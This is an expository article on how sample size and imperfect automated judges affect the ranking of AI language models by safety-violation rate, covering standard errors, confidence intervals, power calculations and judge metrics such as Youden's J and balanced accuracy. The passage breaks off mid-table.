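# Sample Size and the Ranking of AI Models by Violation Rate

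## How violation rates are measured and used to rank models

Developers, auditors and buyers of AI language models often need to know how frequently a model breaks a safety or content policy, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon or encouraging self-harm. In the usual automated test, testers send the same set of prompts to each model, and a judge labels each response as a violation or as harmless. The testers then report the share of each model's responses labelled as violations and rank the models by that share, lowest first.

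*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its prompts cover 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to specialised advice on health or finance. A group of language models labels each response as violating or nonviolating, and human raters check a small percentage of the labels. The score is the percentage of violating responses, which is converted to a grade between Poor and Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system. A model with 1.5 times as many violations as the reference drops from Good to Fair. If the reference system's rate is 4%, for example, a model with a rate of 6% gets the lower grade.

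AI companies make similar comparisons in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite of a violation rate, a "safe completion rate", and compares the new model with its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with earlier Claude models by how often each gave undesirable responses to harmful requests. These rates depend on the prompts used. OpenAI built its test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

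All these tests try to estimate the **violation rate**, also called prevalence, which is the long-run share of a model's responses that truly break the policy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the true score as the average over that population. The responses that testers collect and judge are the **evaluation samples**, and n is their number per model.

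### Two models, 200 responses each

Suppose Model X has a violation rate of 4% and Model Y a rate of 6%, and a tester collects 200 responses from each. If the judge never errs, the tester would find, on average, 8 violations from Model X and 12 from Model Y.

A single run seldom gives the average. The 200 prompts are one selection out of many that the tester might have written, and models usually generate text with a random element, so the same prompt can bring a refusal one time and a violation the next. Ghosh and colleagues list both among the major sources of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores. Four runs of the invented test might look like this:

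| Run | Violations, Model X | Violations, Model Y | Shares | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 4.0% and 6.0% | right |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 3.0% and 6.5% | right |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 5.0% and 4.5% | wrong |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 4.5% and 4.5% | tie |

In run 3, Model X ranks below Model Y even though it is safer. Model X had only two more violations than average and Model Y three fewer, which was enough to reverse the ranking. How often this happens depends on n and on the difference between the two models' true rates. A tester normally does only one run and does not know the true rates, so they cannot tell from the scores whether their run is like run 1 or run 3.

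### The standard error and the confidence interval

What the tester can do is work out how far a share of this kind typically strays. The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average that is due to the limited sample. For a share p of n independent responses it is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

With n = 200, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for Model X and 1.7 points for Model Y, while the true difference between them is 2 points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many responses. At n = 800, the standard error for Model X is 0.7 points.

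Because p is unknown, the tester uses the observed share in its place. Miller recommends that evaluators report the standard error and the number of questions next to every score, and gives the usual **95% confidence interval** as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For run 3, the intervals are 2.0% to 8.0% for Model X and 1.6% to 7.4% for Model Y, and each contains both models' true rates. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any one interval. If the tester repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

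The simple interval works badly at low violation rates, where well-trained models tend to fall. If a model shows no violations in 200 responses, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never commits a violation. With one, two or three violations in 200, the interval extends below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) evaluated such intervals on simulated tests with known true scores. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96 in the formula.) At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100%. For zero violations in 200 responses, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%, which much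 better reflects the remaining uncertainty.

Both kinds of interval assume independent responses, but evaluations often include the same scenario in ten wordings or several responses to the same prompt. Two hundred responses to 50 prompts generally carry less information than 200 responses to 200 prompts. Miller recomputed standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, and found that accounting for this grouping made them about three times as large.

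### The judge and its errors

A **judge** labels each response as violating or not. It can be a language model with instructions, a classifier trained for the task, or a human annotator. The **measured rate** is the share of a model's responses that the judge labels as violations. It can differ from the violation rate because the judge makes errors. Testers estimate how often the judge errs by using a **golden set**, a collection of responses with trusted labels.

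*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta and the University of Cambridge, gives counts for two real judges on a golden set of 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations and 917 were harmless.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations labelled as violations (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless responses labelled as violations (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
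| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of real violations that the judge labels as violations, and the **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels as violations. **Youden's J** is TPR minus FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. An imperfect judge shrinks the true difference between two models' violation rates to J times its size. **Balanced accuracy** is the average of TPR and (1 minus FPR). It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, but a judge that guesses scores 0.5 instead of 0.

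Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, reverses the order of these two judges and ranks Judge B first. More than nine in ten responses in the golden set were harmless, so having few false alarms raises Judge B's accuracy more than missing 36 of the 83 violations lowers it. A judge that labelled every response harmless would have an accuracy of 0.92, higher than either judge, but a J of zero.

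Suppose Judge A labels the responses of Models X and Y. Of Model X's 200 responses, on average 8 are violations and 192 are harmless. Judge A labels about 6 of the 8 and about 28 of the 192 as violations, 34 in all, for a measured rate of 17%. For Model Y, it labels about 9 of 12 violations and 27 of 188 harmless responses as violations, 36 in all, for a measured rate of 18%. The true rates are 4% and 6%. Most of the responses Judge A labels as violations are false alarms, and both models have almost the same number of them.

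*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which this distortion changes direction. Restated for violations, the measured rate is too high on average when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low when it is above. For Judge A this point is about 38%, so the measured rate overstates the problem for any reasonably safe model. A confidence interval does not correct for this. For a measured rate of 17% from 200 responses, the interval runs from 11.8% to 22.2%, well above 4%, because it estimates how often the judge applies the label "violation", whether or not the label is right.

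### Scoring a judge by the ranking it produces

If a judge inflates every model's violation rate in much the same way, its rates can still rank the models correctly, so Collot and colleagues score judges only on the order. **Ranking accuracy** is the share of model pairs that a judge's measured rates put in the true order. Five models form ten pairs, so a judge whose rates order nine of them correctly has a ranking accuracy of 0.9. Collot and colleagues count a tie between two measured rates as a miss.

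The **rank-optimal judge** is the candidate with the highest ranking accuracy. The **ranking gap** is the ranking accuracy of the rank-optimal judge minus that of the chosen judge. If Judge A has a ranking accuracy of 0.9 on the five models and Judge B has 0.8, but the tester picked Judge B for its higher plain accuracy, then Judge A is rank-optimal and the ranking gap is 0.1, or one pair in ten.

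The gap compares judges only with one another, so it can be zero even when the ranking is poor, as it would be if both judges ordered only six pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy is also calculated from a finite number of responses, so a judge may be rank-optimal partly by chance. Computing either the gap or ranking accuracy requires the true violation rates, which testers of real models do not have.

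### Evaluation samples and golden-set labels

The number of evaluation samples, n, limits how precisely the tester knows each model's measured rate. It is easily confused with the number of golden-set labels, which limits how precisely the tester knows the judge's accuracy.

Adding golden labels does not make up for having too few evaluation samples, and adding evaluation samples does not make up for having too few golden labels. A hundred thousand golden labels would establish Judge A's error rates almost exactly, but the tester in run 3 would still have counted only 10 violations from Model X and 9 from Model Y. Lee and colleagues show that as n grows without limit, the uncertainty from the evaluation samples vanishes, and the width of the interval around a corrected rate depends only on the golden set. This matters in practice because an automated judge can label thousands more responses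 at little cost, while trusted labels usually require people.

The total size of a golden set can also be misleading, because only the real violations are used to estimate the TPR and only the harmless responses to estimate the FPR. In the golden set above, Judge A's TPR has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, based on 83 violations, while its FPR has a standard error of 1.2 points, based on 917 harmless responses. An even split would be better, but, as Collot and colleagues note, violations are rare and costly to collect, and whoever assembles the set does not know the labels beforehand.

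### One response at a time

So far, the judge has labeled one response at a time. Many other evaluations show the judge two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls the two methods direct assessment and pairwise comparison; other papers call them pointwise and pairwise judging. The subject here is pointwise judging. A pairwise test gives the share of comparisons a model wins, and a model can win most of them when both responses break the policy or when neither does.

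Pairwise and absolute scoring also have different error rates. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant but attractive features to responses and found that about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of absolute scores. The suitable metric differs too. Plain accuracy is misleading when violations are rare, but it suits a pairwise judge because pairwise labels are balanced by construction.

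### Kinds of evidence

Probability theory can give the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order for any pair of true rates, any n and any judge with known TPR and FPR. The result is only as accurate as its assumptions, which usually include that the judge errs equally often on every model. Simulations extend the calculation to many models and several candidate judges at once. Because the experimenter sets the true rates, they can measure the ranking gap directly, though its size depends on which models and judges they chose to simulate.

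Studies of correction methods use golden-set labels to estimate true rates from measured ones, and can show whether the correction changes the models' ranking or only their estimated rates. Experiments with real judges can reveal errors that favour particular models, which a larger sample does not remove. Re-analyses of public leaderboards use published results to estimate how many of the places would stay the same in a fresh sample. They do this without the true rates, so they cannot establish that the judge was right. Published safety evaluations show how many responses testers collect in practice and whether they report error bars. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comment from NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

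## Probability theory: how sample size affects the order of two models

A tester who knew the true violation rates could calculate how often the safer model would rank lower, as it did in run 3. The calculation is simplest if the judge never errs, each model gets its own random selection of prompts, and every response is an independent draw.

The statistics for comparing two models are decades old, but evaluators of language models made little use of them until recently. Miller's 2024 paper, the usual starting point, showed them how to calculate the standard error of the difference between two scores and how to work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, credits Card and colleagues with arguing earlier, in 2020, that comparisons of language systems routinely used too few examples. Work since 2024 has mostly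 dealt with cases that Miller treated briefly or left out, such as very small tests and rankings of many models.

### The chance of the right order

Let p1 be the lower of the two true rates, p2 the higher, and Δ the gap between them. When two estimates are independent, their squared standard errors add up, so the standard error of the difference is

sqrt((p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))/n).

For Model X, at 4%, p(1 − p) is 0.0384, and for Model Y, at 6%, it is 0.0564. The sum is 0.0948, so with n = 200, the standard error of the difference is sqrt(0.0948/200) = 0.0218, or 2.18 percentage points. The true gap of 2 points is therefore 0.92 standard errors.

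If the tester repeated the test many times, the observed differences would form roughly a bell curve centred on the true gap. The order comes out right whenever the observed difference is above zero, that is, whenever bad luck takes away less than the whole gap. The chance of this is approximately

Φ(Δ / sqrt((p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))/n)).

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 0.5, so two models with equal rates come out in either order equally often. Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. For Models X and Y at n = 200, Φ(0.92) is 0.82, so they come out in the correct order 82% of the time.

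| n per model | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Chance of the right order | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.08 points | 0.65 | 74% | 10% |
| 200 | 2.18 points | 0.92 | 82% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 points | 2.05 | 98% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 0.69 points | 2.90 | 99.8% | 83% |

### Why significance takes more responses

The last column of the table shows a stricter goal. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time if the two models were equally safe. **Power** is the chance that a test finds a significant difference when a gap of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%.

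To reach 80% power, the true gap has to lie above the 1.96 threshold by a further 0.84 standard errors, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. The gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / Δ².

For Models X and Y, this is 7.85 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 responses per model. Miller's own formula has the same structure but assumes that both models answer the same questions, which usually lowers the number. Kotawala describes it as a formula for unpaired samples, but Miller's derivation is explicitly for paired ones. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 for any new test.

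An 80% chance of getting the order right requires a gap of 0.84 standard errors, which Models X and Y reach at about 168 responses each. That is about one eleventh of the 1,860 needed for an 80% chance of a significant difference, and the ratio, (2.80/0.84)², is the same for any pair of rates. Significance takes more responses because the observed difference must be large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, not just on the correct side of zero. A difference that large is unlikely at n = 200. Even run 2, which exaggerated the gap to 3.5 points, reached only 1.65 standard errors, which is not significant.

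Whether a study should aim for the correct order or a significant difference depends on how its results will be used. A buyer choosing between two otherwise equal models does best to take the one with the lower observed rate, even if the difference is not significant. A developer who announces that a new model is safer than its predecessor could be wrong, and a significance test limits how often such claims are made about equally safe models. Some planners aim for the correct order. The power analysis in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), for example, counts a simulated study as a success if it recovers the ranking. The estimated success rate was 87% at a sample size of 60 and 92% at 80, so 80 met the study's 90% target.

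A significant result can also come from a test that was too small to produce one reliably. Kotawala divides the actual n by the n that would give 80% power for the observed gap, and calls the result the **resolution ratio**. A difference of 1.96 standard errors has a ratio of (1.96/2.80)², or 0.49, so the test had about half the responses needed for 80% power. For a single pair, as Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio adds no information beyond the p-value. Readers can use it to work out how much larger the next test should be.

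### Smaller gaps and lower rates

The formula divides by Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the required sample. For rates of 4.5% and 5.5%, which have the same midpoint as before, 80% power requires about 7,450 responses per model. At n = 200, the chance of ranking the two models correctly drops from 82% to 68%.

Lower rates require more prompts, even when one model's violation rate is still 1.5 times the other's. At 0.4% and 0.6%, the sum of the p(1 − p) terms is about a tenth of what it was, but Δ² is a hundredth, so the required n rises about tenfold, to 19,500. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per model, which agrees with the formula above. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. In Kaur's simulations, it had 23% power to detect that difference, even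 with a more lenient one-sided test.

### Ties and zeros

The bell curve approximates violation counts poorly when a tester expects only one or two violations, because the curve is smooth and symmetric, while counts are whole numbers that cannot go below zero. These differences hardly matter when the tester expects dozens.

With 200 responses each, the 0.4% and 0.6% models have expected counts of 0.8 and 1.2 violations. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count, the order is right 45% of the time, wrong 25% of the time, and tied 30% of the time. Nearly half of the ties are zero against zero. The formula with Φ gives 61%, which is close to the chance of the right order if the tester settles every tie by tossing a coin. Ties have a smaller effect for Models X and Y, whose 82% at n = 200 corresponds to about 79% right, 6% tied and 15% wrong. Collot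 and colleagues count ties as misses, so the chances of the right order under their rule are the lower figures of 45% and 79%.

A count of zero limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the **rule of three**. After 200 responses without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%. Two models that both score zero are tied, but either could have any true rate below that limit.

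Kaur uses the same calculation to show that putting an upper limit on one model's rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. A model with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing no violations in 299 prompts, so a few hundred prompts without a violation are enough to rule out a rate that high. Comparing 1% with 0.5% takes the 4,670 per model mentioned above. Finding no violations also becomes less informative as violations become rarer. A 0.5% model is 14 times as likely as a 1% model to produce no violations in 520 responses, but a 0.05% model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as a 0.1% model.

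### Intervals for small counts

Three common alternatives to the simple interval handle small counts better. The **Wilson interval** contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed share. The **exact interval**, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the probability of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%. A **Bayesian interval** starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the data. If all rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible under the prior, the updated distribution after k violations in n responses is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%.

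| Method | 0 violations in 200 | 2 violations in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (central limit theorem) | 0 to 0 | −0.38% to 2.38% |
| Wilson | 0 to 1.88% | 0.27% to 3.57% |
| Exact | 0 to 1.83% | 0.12% to 3.57% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.82% | 0.31% to 3.55% |

The three alternatives nearly agree on the upper limit, which is usually the end that matters for safety, while the simple interval puts it more than a percentage point too low. (For zero violations their limits are above the rule of three's 1.5% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.)

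A position paper by Bowyer and colleagues argues against using the simple interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true scores at random and simulated 200 tests for each score at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, then repeated the whole procedure five times. The simple interval and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, both did poorly at small sizes. The exact interval tended to be wider than necessary. When two models were compared on small tests, the simple interval contained the true difference far less often than its nominal 95%, while Bayesian intervals stayed close to that rate.

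Bowyer and colleagues drew true scores evenly between 0 and 100% in their main experiment, so few of the simulated models resembled a well-trained model on a safety test. The simple interval does worse for such models. By binomial calculation, with a true rate of 1% and n = 200, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 86.5% of the time, mainly because 13% of runs have no violations and give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contains it 94.8% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the simple interval is safe. Low rates illustrate why, because the interval's reliability depends on the expected number of violations, which for 200 responses is two at a true rate of 1% and twenty at 10%.

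Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate when the number of questions is large, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. When every model has the same sample size, the model with fewer violations ranks first whichever interval the tester reports.

Unlike the other intervals, the Bayesian method gives a direct probability that one model is safer than the other. The tester draws many pairs of rates from the two updated distributions and counts how often the first is lower. For run 1, with 8 violations against 12, this gives about an 81% probability that Model X is safer. For run 3, with 10 against 9, it gives about a 59% probability that Model Y is safer. This favours the wrong model, but the tester can see from a probability so close to 50% that the evidence is weak. These probabilities depend on the prior, and a tester with good reason to expect low rates could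 choose a different one.

### Rankings of several models

With more than two models, the expected number of misordered pairs is the sum of each pair's probability of being misordered. This holds even though some pairs share a model, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

Suppose five models have true rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the tester collects 200 responses from each. Counting a tie as half an error, the ten pairs have these chances of error:

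| Distance in the true ranking | Pairs | Chance of error for each pair | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4 | 12% to 24% | 0.76 |
| Two places apart | 3 | 2% to 7% | 0.14 |
| Three or four places apart | 3 | below 1% | 0.01 |

On average, about 0.9 of the ten pairs come out in the wrong order, and more than four fifths of these errors are between neighbouring models. The tail of a bell curve thins out quickly, so doubling the gap between two models cuts the chance of an error by far more than half. At n = 1,000, the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls to 0.12, almost all of it from neighbours.

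Adding models within the same range of violation rates makes adjacent models harder to order. If twenty models had rates evenly spaced between 2% and 10%, adjacent models would be 0.42 percentage points apart, and a tester with 200 responses would correctly order two of them near the middle of the ranking only about 57% of the time. The tester could still tell the models at the top of the ranking from those at the bottom.

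Testing every pair of models for significance makes a false positive more likely, because each additional test could produce one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's two-model methods to any number of models. In simulations of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six language models to 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after it. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that automates such corrections.

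Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of responses needed. With five models and ten pairs, each test has to meet a 0.5% significance level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. Detecting the gap between 4% and 6% with 80% power then takes about 3,150 responses per model instead of 1,860. For a given number of responses, the chance of ranking the two models correctly stays the same, because the correction only changes which differences the tester can claim, not the measured rates.

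### Why the apparent best model is partly lucky

Chance usually accounts for part of the top-ranked model's score, an effect known as the **winner's curse**. If ten models all have a true violation rate of 5% and each gives 200 responses, the average count is 10 violations, but the lowest of the ten counts averages about 5.6. The top-ranked model therefore has a measured rate of about 2.8% on average, although it is no safer than the others. Its confidence interval does not account for this because the formula assumes that the tester chose the model before seeing the results.

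Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect in *SOTA or Luck?* for leaderboards where the highest score wins. They show that, among models with equal true scores, the expected exaggeration of the top score shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), as the standard error does. In the example above, increasing the sample from 200 to 800 responses would reduce the exaggeration from 2.2 points to about 1.1.

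To estimate how much the winner's score is exaggerated in a real ranking, Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a random subset of the test items, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full test. They then scale the average excess down to the full sample size. In simulations with known true scores, modelled on a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, the winner's score was too high by an average of 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 points after it. In their proof, they assume groups of models with exactly equal true scores, and they warn that the method can overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise. A tester with some budget left can avoid the problem by collecting new responses from the winner and reporting only the rate from those.

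### When responses are not independent

The sample sizes above count independent responses. When prompts come in families, such as ten wordings of the same request, the usual adjustment divides n by the **design effect**, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same family. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 responses carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The chance of ordering Models X and Y correctly then drops from 82% to 75%.

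In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a much higher correlation, with ρ about 0.74, on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.034. Neither set is a safety test, and the difference between them suggests that testers should estimate ρ for their own prompts.

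Qiu also found that a tester can estimate the correlation in advance. From a pilot with 15 of the original questions behind the templates, Qiu predicted that concentrating the problems in ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured figure on other questions was 3.52. Estimating the correlation from the test itself worked less well when there were few templates. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

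Sampling several responses per prompt has similar limits. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the randomness of the model's answers. Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, a second answer per prompt removes a third of the variance, and more answers can remove at most two thirds in total. On a safety test where a few prompts nearly always produce a violation and the rest almost never do, repeated answers would reduce the variance very little, and the tester would do better to add new prompts instead.

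## Probability theory: what an imperfect judge adds to the sample needed

The sample sizes above assume a judge that never errs. The simplest way to account for a real judge's errors is to assume that the judge has the same TPR and the same FPR on every model. The other assumptions stay the same.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

A response can receive the label "violation" in two ways. Either it breaks the policy and the judge catches it, which happens for a share TPR·p of all responses, or it is harmless and the judge raises a false alarm, which happens for a share FPR·(1 − p). The long-run measured rate, q, is the sum:

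q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + J·p.

The measured rate rises linearly with the true rate. It equals the FPR for a model with no violations and rises by J points for each percentage point of true violations. If two models' true rates differ by Δ, their measured rates differ by J·Δ, because the FPR is the same for both and cancels. Judge A, with a J of 0.61, reduces the 2-point difference between Models X and Y to 1.23 points, and Judge B, with a J of 0.49, reduces it to 0.98 points.

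Collot and colleagues base their case for J on this slope. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, derives it from regression. If violations count as 1 and harmless responses as 0, the line that best predicts the judge's label from the true label has a slope of J, which Powers calls informedness.

With unlimited samples, only the sign of J matters for the ranking. The tester would observe each model's measured rate q exactly, and if J is above 0, a model with a higher true rate always has a higher q. Even a judge with a J of 0.01 would rank every model correctly. A judge with a J below 0 would reverse the whole ranking, which the tester could correct by swapping the judge's labels. If J is exactly 0, all models have the same q and their order is due to chance. The difference in ranking accuracy between any two judges with positive J therefore shrinks to zero as n grows, so a tester choosing between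 them has to compare how they perform with a limited sample.

### The chance of the right order

Putting measured rates in place of true ones in the earlier formula gives the chance of the right order:

Φ(J·Δ / sqrt((q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2))/n)).

The judge shrinks the difference in the numerator of this fraction. It also changes the noise in the denominator, because q(1 − q) grows as q approaches 50%. When violations are rare, false alarms push the measured rate up from a few percent, which adds noise.

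Judge A gives Models X and Y long-run measured rates of 17.0% and 18.2%. At n = 200, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for true labels, so the measured difference of 1.23 points is only 0.32 standard errors. The chance of ranking the models correctly drops from 82% to 63%. To have an 80% chance of ranking them correctly, the tester needs about 1,360 responses per model instead of 168. To have 80% power to find a significant difference, the tester needs about 15,100 responses per model instead of about 1,860.

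If the two models have similar rates, their measured rates are both close to a single value q, and the formula simplifies to

Φ((J / sqrt(q(1 − q))) · Δ · sqrt(n/2)).

Only the first factor depends on the judge, so the best judge for ranking these models is the one with the highest J / sqrt(q(1 − q)). This is not necessarily the judge with the highest J.

### What a judged response is worth

This criterion is closely related to the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, written **φ** (a lower-case phi, unrelated to the Φ of the bell curve). With labels again coded as 1 and 0, the covariance is the chance that both labels are 1, which is TPR·p, minus the product of their averages, p·q. This simplifies to J·p(1 − p). Dividing by the two standard deviations, sqrt(p(1 − p)) and sqrt(q(1 − q)), gives

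φ = J · sqrt(p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))).

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the same relation under the name that is more common in machine learning. Since sqrt(p(1 − p)) is the same for every judge, φ orders judges exactly as J / sqrt(q(1 − q)) does. Substituting it into the chance of the right order gives

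Φ(Δ / sqrt(2p(1 − p)/(φ²n))),

which is the formula for a perfect judge with φ²n responses in place of n. In other words, n judged responses are worth about φ²n truly labelled ones. At a violation rate of 5%, Judge A has a φ of 0.35 and a φ² of 0.124, so it takes about eight of its labels to replace one true label.

The same rule applies in genetics, where researchers often test a marker near a disease gene because they have not measured the gene itself. If the squared correlation between marker and gene is r², the study needs 1/r² times as many people as one that measures the gene directly. Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg (2013) discuss this use in *Windfalls and pitfalls* and trace the rule to the theory of psychological testing, in which the reliability of a score is its squared correlation with the true score.

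A hospital trial provides a check with a real text classifier. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, needed to identify which of 2,512 patients had a documented conversation about the goals of their care. With perfect labels, the smallest difference between its two groups that the trial could detect with 80% power would have been 5.4 percentage points. With the classifier's labels (TPR 0.825, FPR 0.108), that rose to 7.6 points. At the 33.5% rate they assumed for the control group, these error rates give a φ of 0.71, and 5.4 divided by 0.71 is 7.6. Their simulations, with 10,000 repetitions per setting, agreed closely with their power calculations.

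A classifier can have a high J but a low φ. Chicco and colleagues describe one with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.05 on data where one case in a thousand is positive. Its J is 0.94, but nearly all of its positive labels are false alarms, so its φ is only 0.136 and about 54 of its labels are worth one true label.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how false alarms affect a related task, certifying that a model meets a safety limit. The researchers fixed the TPR at 0.95 and raised the FPR across four settings, from 0.05 to 0.75. Their test kept the risk of certifying an unsafe model below 5% at every setting, but it lost power as the FPR rose, until the judge's noise outweighed the benefit of a larger sample. For a violation rate of 25%, φ² at the four settings works out to 0.76, 0.38, 0.16 and 0.05.

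*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for judges used alongside a smaller set of human labels. The judge's squared correlation with the human labels should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Judge A has a balanced accuracy of 0.81, but at a 5% violation rate its squared correlation is below 0.2.

### The case for balanced accuracy

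Collot and colleagues (EACL, a computational linguistics conference, March 2026) recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as J. They argue that a metric should not depend on the share of violations in the golden set or on which class the tester calls positive, and that it should reflect performance on both classes.

The usual alternatives each fail at least one of these requirements. Precision, the share of flagged responses that really are violations, falls when violations are rare, even if the judge is unchanged. The F1 score combines precision with the TPR and ignores harmless responses that the judge labels correctly. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of violations in the golden set. Collot and colleagues reject Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between annotators, partly because it can fall towards zero when one class is rare.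 φ meets the second and third requirements but fails the first.

The first requirement matters in practice because the mix of a golden set often depends on how someone happened to collect it. Chicco and colleagues, who generally favour φ, acknowledge this with an example. One classifier has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3, measured on balanced data. Another is better on both counts, at 0.8 and 0.2, but its test data has 5% positives. The published φ is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order, while J ranks them correctly, at 0.4 and 0.6. Chicco and colleagues recommend J for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets.

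*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports that J and balanced accuracy do not change with prevalence, whereas φ is lower when prevalence is very low or very high. Li's *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared 18 metrics across 156 data scenarios and found that metrics less affected by prevalence ranked a set of models more consistently.

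Finally, Collot and colleagues argue that a judge with a higher slope, J, preserves more of the true difference and "produces stronger, more reliable signals when comparing models". The first claim follows from the derivation above, but reliability also depends on the noise term q(1 − q), which J leaves out. Li's result does not settle the question either, because a consistent ordering of judges is an advantage only if the same judge is best at every violation rate.

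### Two pairs of judges

Collot and colleagues illustrate their argument with two pairs of real judges and publish the full counts for each. The sample sizes below are new calculations from those counts.

The first pair is Judges A and B. Like accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) are higher for Judge B. Collot and colleagues call this the wrong choice because Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy. For ranking Models X and Y, the two judges compare as follows:

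| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Measured rates for 4% and 6% | 17.0% and 18.2% | 9.5% and 10.5% |
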